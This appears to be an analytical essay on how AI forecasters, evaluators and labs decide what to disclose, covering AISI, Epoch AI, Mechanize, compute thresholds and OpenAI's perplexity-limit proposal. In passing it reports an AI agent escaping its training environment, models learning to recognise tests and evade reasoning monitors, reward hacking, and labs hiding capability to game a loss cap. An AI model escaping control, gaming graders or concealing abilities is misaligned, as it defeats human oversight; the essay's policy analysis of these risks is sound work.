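AISI can learn more than any independent forecaster because companies let it test models before release. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate its tests. It would publish only some results, and leave out proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. In an early report that May, it referred to five models by colours instead of names.

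AISI has since become more specific in at least some cases. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. This month's report on its hardest simulated network names the two OpenAI models that broke in and gives the time and cost. AISI still doesn't appear to have a public rule for deciding when a trend in dangerous capabilities is too dangerous to publish. Its 2024 statement would let it withhold such a trend on security grounds, but outsiders wouldn't know if it did.

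Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a more systematic way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with an international network of similar bodies. For each type of information, they would consider whether it includes sensitive proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, they would share it by default. If either is clearly yes, they would withhold it from the network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They would decide less clear cases individually.

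| Tier | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Capability forecasts, risk estimates, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before a model's release, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, model weights | Don't share with the whole network |

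Thurnherr puts capability forecasts in the middle tier because they can help countries prepare and agree on the risks, but might also encourage a criminal to steal a model if they show that AI will soon be useful for a particular crime. That is a good reason for caution about forecasts of specific misuse, but a much weaker reason to restrict a general timeline, which gives thieves little idea of what to do with a stolen model.

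Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and need dividing. Judged by the two questions, a timeline based entirely on public data would usually belong in the lowest tier, since it contains no company secrets and a leak would reveal nothing that analysts couldn't work out. A forecast that relied on an unreleased model's test results would belong in the highest tier. Forecasts that combine public facts in a way that points to a neglected danger would be difficult to classify.

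The framework also leaves out investors and the general public, because it covers only sharing between governments. Even among governments, each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, so a document that is safe to send to one ally may not be safe to send to the whole network. If each of ten institutes independently had a 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

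### Dividing a risk estimate into layers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to propose another form of tiered disclosure. It covers models that estimate the probability and size of a disaster, particularly from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Workshop participants wanted modellers to share general findings widely and give detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. What each body received could depend on its security clearance and legal responsibilities.

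The details of a forecast might need more protection than its result. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker with AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the last. The overall chance of success is about 7%. Publishing only that figure would warn officials about the threat without telling an attacker much about how to carry out the attack. Publishing all five probabilities would show defenders which step to protect, but it would also show attackers where to concentrate their effort. If they raised their chance at the last step to 50%, the overall chance would rise to about 33%.

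Jackson and colleagues report that participants thought a model's structure might often be more useful to share than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. In the example, this would mean publishing the five steps but not their probabilities. However, the list of steps could be the most dangerous part if nobody has thought of the attack. The participants wanted to reserve some structural details for trusted bodies, but the paper doesn't settle which ones.

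Most inputs to a timeline forecast, such as the growth of computing power or of time horizons, are already public, and readers need the numbers to find out why two forecasters disagree. Withholding them would usually protect little and make criticism much harder. Tiered disclosure therefore suits estimates of specific misuse and forecasts that use company secrets better than it suits ordinary timelines.

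The workshop also considered why people might fail to disclose a danger when they should. Someone who discloses a threat before a defence exists may face lawsuits or damage to their reputation, so participants suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. They also thought that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it.

METR mostly avoids that conflict by accepting no payment for its evaluations and no donations from AI companies. But it accepts free use of their models, which can be very valuable. In March, thieves stole one of its access keys and, in three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR.

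### Which rules outsiders could check

Outsiders can check a disclosure rule only if breaking it would leave visible evidence. Epoch AI's promise to disclose its sponsors is therefore easier to check than its 2022 procedure for objections. Only Epoch AI's staff would know if it ignored a colleague's objection to a publication, whereas an unlisted major client could be revealed by the client itself or by an employee. This happened in effect when mathematicians learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Outsiders still can't check everything, because Epoch AI may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

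METR labels 12 of the 15 evaluation reports in its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so another laboratory could repeat the tests without asking permission, which outsiders can't do for an unreleased model.

The companies could contradict METR if it misdescribed their right to approve a report, since they know what they signed. But they have no reason to complain about an omission that favours them. The option to withdraw silently is the hardest part to check. Four companies appear in the pilot report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. METR could fix this in future by naming every participant at the start, although some companies might then refuse to join.

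Metaculus keeps a dated public record of the community's predictions, so anyone can check how they changed and how accurate they were. The record doesn't show which questions moderators rejected. The AI Futures Project's dated updates also make it hard to revise a forecast quietly, but they give no information about forecasts the group decided not to publish.

A detailed written rule doesn't solve this problem by itself. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* reproduces the AI company's exact instructions to staff on handling dangerous information about how to build AGI. Because the policy is public, outsiders can criticise it and employees can cite it when a manager breaks it. But readers can't see how the company applies it, and it is meant to prevent accidental leaks, not to decide whether publishing a forecast would do more harm than good.

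Groups could make their restraint more visible by publishing an annual count of the projects they reviewed, changed, delayed and dropped because of possible harm. When a reader asked Sevilla for such figures in 2022, someone in the discussion objected that organisations with secret projects might have to lie, but later decided that this was overthinking it. Sevilla gave approximate numbers without identifying any topics. Readers could use similar figures each year to check whether a group still used its procedure, though not whether it had withheld the right things.

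## The founding of Mechanize by former Epoch AI researchers

Researchers can also use what they know in a new job without publishing it. On 17 April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced the company Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded. Besiroglu and Erdil had also helped correct the constants in the Chinchilla paper.

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described a plan to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They measured the market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They bet that most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from genius-level AI making discoveries.

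Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a job. For example, the model might receive a buggy program, an instruction to fix it and the tools a programmer would use. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and the model's developer uses the scores as rewards in training. Mechanize sells these environments to leading AI labs and doesn't train models itself.

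The company's backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison, who also invested in Aschenbrenner's fund. Marcus Abramovitch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas are also backers. Website Planet reported that Besiroglu had also named Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but Dean isn't on the company's own list.

Six weeks after the launch, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu published *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), about the job that became the company's first target. AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) reported that by September Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 and, according to two sources, was already working with Anthropic. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists between 30 and 50 employees and an investment of $9.1 million in April 2026. The investors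 valued the company at $500 million, so they received less than 2% of it.

### Money meant for AI safety

Epoch AI got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to Slashdot's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*. Open Philanthropy also funded a lot of work on AI risk, and critics felt that money meant to make AI safer had trained people who were now speeding up AI development. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

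On a forum for effective altruists, one member noted that in early 2023 Epoch AI had been raising money to last until September 2025. The member asked whether an organisation whose views change during such a long period should offer to return its unspent money. For example, the member thought a progressive campaign group that became moderate shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new position. But the member thought any change at Epoch AI was smaller, and that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

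Defenders replied that the founders had publicly doubted the case for AI catastrophe for years. One recalled a recorded discussion in which Barnett and Erdil came close to mocking the usual arguments for it. Barnett has argued at length that faster AI development would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing enough long-term harm to outweigh them.

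This is a good answer to the charge of betrayal, since nobody in the discussion identified a promise the founders had broken. It doesn't show that their company is harmless because, as another member pointed out, people can act consistently with their beliefs and still do something bad.

The claim that safety money trained the founders is partly right. Grants helped pay them while they studied AI progress and became known for it, but they weren't beginners when they started at Epoch. Welcome to the Jungle's *Software Engineer, Mechanize* lists earlier jobs at Metaculus for both Besiroglu and Barnett, and a research post at MIT for Besiroglu.

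### From testing models to training them

Dyos quotes an X user who took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been contributing directly to work on frontier models. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch AI for using its benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Neither the X user nor Habryka offered evidence that the founders had taken any test problems with them.

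The evidence that their skills were transferable is much better. Mechanize tells job applicants that they will write software tasks, each with a prompt and a way of scoring the result, and that labs use these tasks to train or measure models. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. An employee of one such company estimated that customers wanted environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. A researcher thought the people best at the work were probably those who "create benchmarks that actually get used".

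Both jobs require tasks of the right difficulty. If a model always fails or always succeeds at a task, its attempts all get the same score and it has nothing to learn from. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. The grader also has to resist reward hacking, or training will teach the model to cheat.

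Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each one. A lab that buys a bad task for $200 may therefore waste 12 times that amount on computing.

### Whether one company matters

Mechanize has many competitors. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments, and labs also build their own. One forum member thought it odd to worry about a single start-up, since most companies with such grand ambitions fail to achieve them.

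The sums involved support this reply. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Even if Mechanize had a contract for $5 million a quarter, at the high end of what Barber and Denain heard about, it would get only 2% of that budget. If the company disappeared, a lab could buy environments elsewhere.

Mechanize may be harder to replace than its number of competitors suggests. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the main difficulty was producing more tasks without losing quality. Mechanize concentrates on a small number of well-made environments, and few people can make them. Its effect on the pace of AI is probably small, but larger than one would expect from its share of spending.

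One of Mechanize's investors argued on the forum that AI for ordinary jobs was much less worrying than the superhuman geniuses the big labs wanted. This argument became weaker when Mechanize chose to automate software engineering, which is a large part of building AI. Barnett replied that he didn't expect automated programming to set off runaway self-improvement, and that programmers earn a large and growing share of white-collar wages. METR later assessed Anthropic and found a speed-up that counts somewhat against his first point, though it fell well short of runaway self-improvement.

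### The FrontierMath dispute

Three months earlier, Epoch AI had been criticized over its mathematics test, FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was still finishing this reserved set and would give OpenAI only the questions, so that Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the collection, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with another company.

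Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't receive permission until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them. According to AI News, Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, claimed that six of the mathematicians would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's special access.

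Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Critics replied that a lab can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many small experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score.

An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The person who first publicised the dispute found this believable, because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before announcing o3, but expected the company to use them to guide later models. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that Epoch AI's statements about the reserved problems were muddled, because one staff member had suggested that the set already existed while another said the team was still working on it.

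Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. These promises address the secrecy but not the possibility that its work could speed up AI development.

Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath also helped make Mechanize possible, because through it staff got to know a future investor and the kind of customer the company would need. Friedman, later one of Mechanize's backers, had paid for a pilot version of the test. This doesn't suggest that anyone was planning the company at the time.

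### Sevilla's views and Epoch AI's neutrality

When Mechanize launched, Epoch AI reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch AI for about another month. *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) reported complaints that Mechanize had damaged Epoch AI's reputation, and quoted an Epoch AI director who joked about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday.

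Jaime Sevilla, who remained in charge of Epoch AI, then explained that he had helped start the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance he supported faster development, so that people could benefit sooner. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he worried that AI would concentrate power or gradually leave people with less influence.

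He also gave a personal reason, which he called selfish. Explosive growth in 10 years rather than 20 might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He wouldn't accept a delay of 100 years even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since almost everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider such a delay if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He added that he didn't think people actually faced this choice.

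Some critics found this preference for friends and family inappropriate in someone whose work might affect everyone. Others replied that most people care more about those they love, and that Sevilla's relatives could benefit only if a great many other people did too. The underlying disagreement was about how dangerous AI is, since a director who wanted to slow AI down to protect his children would probably have drawn much less criticism.

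Sevilla distinguished his opinions from Epoch AI's. He thought disagreement among its staff helped them work out what would happen, and he wanted the results to be useful to people who disagreed with him. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both relied heavily on Epoch AI's work, although he didn't share their outlook.

This is a strong defence of the data, because an estimate of training compute is equally accurate whether the reader fears AI or wants to build it, and anyone who suspects bias can look for errors. It is weaker for decisions such as which projects to take on and which companies to work for, since a director has a lot of influence over those and outsiders see only the projects that went ahead. Sevilla's openness at least lets funders and readers take his views into account.

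### Knowledge that moves with people

Epoch AI's procedure for objecting to publications couldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, because the company didn't need an unpublished paper. Its founders brought practical skill, contacts and an opinion about where AI would be most valuable, and editing a report would not have taken those away. METR's staff have similar skills, since they also write long tasks and decide how to score them.

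The person most likely to be influenced by a forecast may be its author, who has spent years on the evidence and understands it better than any reader. A forecaster who concludes that automated labour will be worth trillions of dollars has an obvious reason to start a company. The usual argument against publishing is about strangers who read a forecast and act on it, and it leaves out the author.

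Keeping research private could make this worse. If a group doesn't publish a profitable opportunity it finds, staff who leave can pursue it with less competition, while legislators and safety researchers wouldn't learn about it. Withholding the work would protect the public only if the staff also chose not to use it.

Funders have some options, though each has a cost:

- They could ask an organisation's leaders what they think about AI risk and the pace of development, and require them to report major changes. Sevilla said he had changed his mind often and that explaining every change took time, so an annual statement might be more realistic.
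- They could pay in shorter instalments. This would limit how much money an organisation could spend after its aims had changed, but it would also make jobs less secure and give funders more power over what researchers say.
- They could require a non-profit to keep ownership of its benchmarks, refuse any developer exclusive access and charge former staff for commercial use. These terms would protect the test problems but not the skill of writing them.
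- They could require staff to disclose planned ventures early and withdraw from any project that might benefit them.

A ban on joining AI companies would be much harder to enforce. Mechanize has its offices in San Francisco, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, and California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor. Hiring only people who worry about AI might prevent some departures, but they would be more likely to share the same mistakes. Their forecasts would also be less persuasive to anyone who didn't already agree.

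Others have also moved from analysing AI to profiting from it, including Aschenbrenner with his hedge fund. The Information describes LMArena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It began with grants and donations, raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, and was among the existing companies moving into reinforcement learning. LMArena evaluates models rather than forecasting their capabilities, but its expertise is similarly useful to developers.

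These cases don't show that forecasting leads people into AI businesses more often than other technical work does. Many people with the same abilities join a lab without ever working for a non-profit. A funder could get better evidence by comparing where its former grantees and the applicants it turned down now work.

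## Public trend data as a basis for rules and agreements

Published trend data stay available to everyone, including legislators and companies that want to agree on limits, even after the analysts who published them take their skills to AI companies. A rule about powerful models needs a trigger, preferably a number that a company can check before training. The parties to an agreement need a way to detect violations. Each party also needs to know that the others have seen the same facts, since a company will rarely hold back if it thinks its rivals see no danger.

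### Two labs and a memo

Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 2 because the danger falls. A lab that pauses alone loses 4 because it falls behind and the danger remains. A lab that does not pause neither gains nor loses. If *q* is the probability that the other lab will pause, pausing is worth 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is above two-thirds.

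Now suppose a researcher sends both labs a confidential memo proving that the next models will be dangerous. Each lab reads it but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other has. A lab that hasn't read the memo won't pause, so *q* is at most 50%. Both labs carry on, even though both know about the danger.

A few more private messages don't solve this. If Lab A learns that Lab B has read the memo, A still expects B to carry on, because B doesn't know whether A has read it. If B then learns that A has read it, but not that A knows B has read it, B expects A to carry on for the same reason. Publishing the memo makes the danger common knowledge and removes all these doubts at once, provided that each lab can see the other reading it.

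Common knowledge makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee one, because each lab would still continue if it expected the other to. Common knowledge doesn't help at all if a lab would rather race even when its rival pauses.

The cost of pausing alone also arises in practice. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost".

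### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws already set thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
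| What counts | All computing power used for training | The original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
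| How the number can change | The Commission can amend it | A state department recommends changes every year from 2027, and legislators decide |

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before paying for it. The AI Act makes use of this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends.

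Neither law names a dataset, so outsiders can only infer how much public trend data mattered. When European negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission explained that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither company had disclosed its training compute. Epoch AI's public estimate for GPT-4 was about 2 × 10^25, and officials could hardly have set the threshold just below these models without a similar estimate. This is decent evidence that outside estimates influenced the law, but not that Epoch AI's did.

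California took its number from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, by way of an earlier Californian bill. No known model was that large at the time, so American officials seem to have been aiming at the next generation of models.

Public data can also help regulators notice breaches. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. A regulator can compare a list like that with its notifications and ask any developer missing from them to explain. But the estimates for closed models are often rough, so a developer close to the threshold could plausibly say that the estimate was wrong.

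### How falling costs weaken a threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with the same compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate of improvement. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold.

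At those rates, matching a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would now take about 1.6 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^23 operations. The new model would be as capable as the one the EU wanted to regulate but would fall far below the threshold.

The real pace may be slower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, a 1.9-fold gain each year. But these models used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and Patel and Han tested them on relatively easy questions. Even at this slower pace, the compute needed to match the 2023 model would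 have fallen by a factor of more than six.

Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem. As more developers can afford 10^25 operations, the law covers more models that are far from the frontier. The Commission could raise the threshold as the largest models grow, or lower it as training becomes more efficient, but it can't do both with a single number. Either way, it will need current trend data to decide how much to change the threshold. Legislators who adopt a compute threshold therefore create a lasting need for the kind of research that critics of Epoch AI worry about.

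The *International AI Safety Report 2026* brings together evidence about AI's capabilities and risks, including published trends in compute and time horizons, for more than 30 countries and international organisations. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It sets no threshold and recommends no particular policy. It is a better source of common knowledge than a chart on a specialist website, because China, Britain and the EU all backed it and each knows that the others did. However, Time reported that the United States declined to back it after supporting the previous edition. American officials have presumably read it, but other governments can be less confident that the United States accepts its findings.

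### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

These laws and reports depend mainly on what outsiders can estimate or what companies choose to disclose. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that this wouldn't be enough. He expected a leading company to use AI to automate its own research while telling the public very little. Only a small group inside the company, and perhaps a few officials, would know how far the research had progressed. Too few experts would be able to check whether the AI was safe, and the people who controlled it might gain enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo wanted companies to keep the public informed about what their best internal systems could do.

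He had once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway, and he expected China's government to find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Americans but not from the Soviet Union.

One objection is that publishing a company's internal metrics would help its rivals find the right direction and raise money. Kokotajlo's response doesn't fully answer this objection. A rival that is trying as hard as it can may still be trying the wrong thing, and one that has run out of money could try harder if a competitor's results persuaded investors to fund it.

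The objection is more serious for some metrics than for others. If a lab reveals that AI has doubled the speed of its research, rivals learn that something is working but not what. They also learn where to put their researchers if the lab reveals that one stage of training has suddenly started to improve much faster. OpenAI published a figure of this second kind in November 2026.

### OpenAI's proposal

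The purpose of the release was to make limits possible. Pachocki wanted perplexity to become a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. A long extract in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) gives the details. Pachocki expected that as models improved, they would get better at recognising tests and current methods of checking them would work less well. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and wouldn't cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

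OpenAI's figures also indicate how little time there may be to negotiate. Pachocki linked a log-perplexity of 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics, and 0.70 is the edge of the window where he expects further transformative capabilities. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity would take about two years and nine months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the rate since February, it would take less than five months.

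The faster rate may not last if, as gw argues, it came from a backlog of research and spare computing power, which OpenAI could use up only once. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Officials choosing between these views would want loss figures from the next few models, which is a good reason to keep publishing such figures.

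Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. As a measure of capability, they named perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it and how, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

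### Whether loss is a good yardstick

Loss has a large advantage over compute because it improves when a lab finds a more efficient training method. A developer could use better data to stay below 10^25 operations, but the improvement would still appear in its model's loss. A METR employee, speaking personally in a reaction collected by Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Labs can also use a scaling law to predict loss before they start a large run, whereas they can't test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Loss also keeps changing as models improve, unlike scores on many older tests, which are now too high to distinguish between models.

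Critics found several problems, the simplest of which is that labs measure loss differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 17.5 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 25 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.70. If the second splits it into 30, its average is 0.58. A minimum allowed loss of 0.65 would stop the second model but not the first. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit.

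Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this example, since both models would score 0.175. The labs would also have to use the same text. Each lab currently tests its models on its own private code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that labs couldn't train on it.

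Even OpenAI's own figures may not be perfectly comparable. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

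A more serious problem is that pretraining loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who answered Pachocki on 4 December, illustrated this with a capability index. Oaoage gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

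A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress that came with reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on the index while their loss barely changed. Compute thresholds do better than a limit on loss would, because both the AI Act and SB 53 count the computing power that developers use for reinforcement learning.

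In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If closed labs are similar, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain, particularly because labs under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably find ways to build smarter AI despite the cap.

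Kaplan feared that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, and that labs could develop better training methods during the limit and use them once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues describe this as an overhang of unused research, which a spy could steal or a lab could use to catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement, so they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

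Labs could also game the measure, and under a cap they would do so by making their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, the model's loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, and could retrain the model briefly to bring out any ability the lab had hidden. Other cases are harder to judge. If a lab trains its model to predict several tokens at once, its ordinary loss score might get worse for good technical reasons.

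It is also unclear where to set the limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from a few models and doesn't claim to know what will happen there. A cautious agreement could set the first limit above the window, but it might then be too late to negotiate, since OpenAI already has an internal model ahead of its released ones.

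Larsen and colleagues still conclude that a cap would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect labs and auditors to improve the rules over time, and note that an overhang does net harm only if the later surge outweighs the time gained. Their judgement is persuasive if a cap is the start of a broader agreement, but much less so if labs adopt it in place of one. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination covers more of the danger, but outsiders would need access to a lab to check the last two measures, and labs would have more definitions to dispute.

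### Coordination and competition

OpenAI's release helped coordination. It put public pressure on Anthropic to do the same, and 12 days later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, describing this as "responding in kind". Kaplan also offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for revealing more than Anthropic had, and Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish too. Anthropic very likely published its curve because OpenAI had gone first, so this is one of the few cases where the effect of a publication on a rival lab is fairly clear.

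Publishing the figures also let outsiders criticise the proposal. METR analysed the trend within two days, and by 2 December independent writers had pointed out the token problem, estimated the effect of a cap and described how labs might cheat. If Pachocki had sent the figures only to Anthropic, the two companies might have found these flaws themselves, but governments and other labs would have had no reason to trust whatever measure the two agreed on.

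So far, though, the release has led to more disclosure but not to restraint. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei announced this on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, but he attributed the delay mainly to the need for better security and alignment. He had also called for slower development before Pachocki's post, which links to Amodei's essay. Anthropic might well have made the same decision without seeing OpenAI's loss figures. Those figures also can't show whether Anthropic keeps its promise to wait, since only people inside the company know when it starts using a new model for research.

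Competitors probably benefit too, though this is harder to see. A trailing competitor that had moved most of its money into reinforcement learning could conclude, as Raschka did, that pretraining is still worthwhile, and move some back. But it wouldn't learn how OpenAI had achieved the improvement. Two weeks was too short for any response to appear in a finished model, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

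OpenAI stood to gain from a steep curve, which appeals to investors and recruits whatever its effect on safety. Altman and Brockman are open about the commercial side in their post, saying that competition drives progress and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. The choice of measure can also favor particular labs. A limit just beyond OpenAI's best model would leave OpenAI in front while letting followers catch up until they reached the limit. The labs would then be closely matched, which in the race models is when they are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also has an interest in rejecting a measure that would make it look closer to the limit in a careless comparison.

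The same figures served both purposes, which was hard to avoid at first because other labs couldn't discuss where to set a limit without seeing how loss had changed and what models could do at each level. Later figures can be less detailed. A trusted auditor could measure each new model on a secret shared text and announce only whether it had crossed the agreed limit. Everyone would then know whether the others were complying, but rivals would learn much less about how fast each lab was improving.
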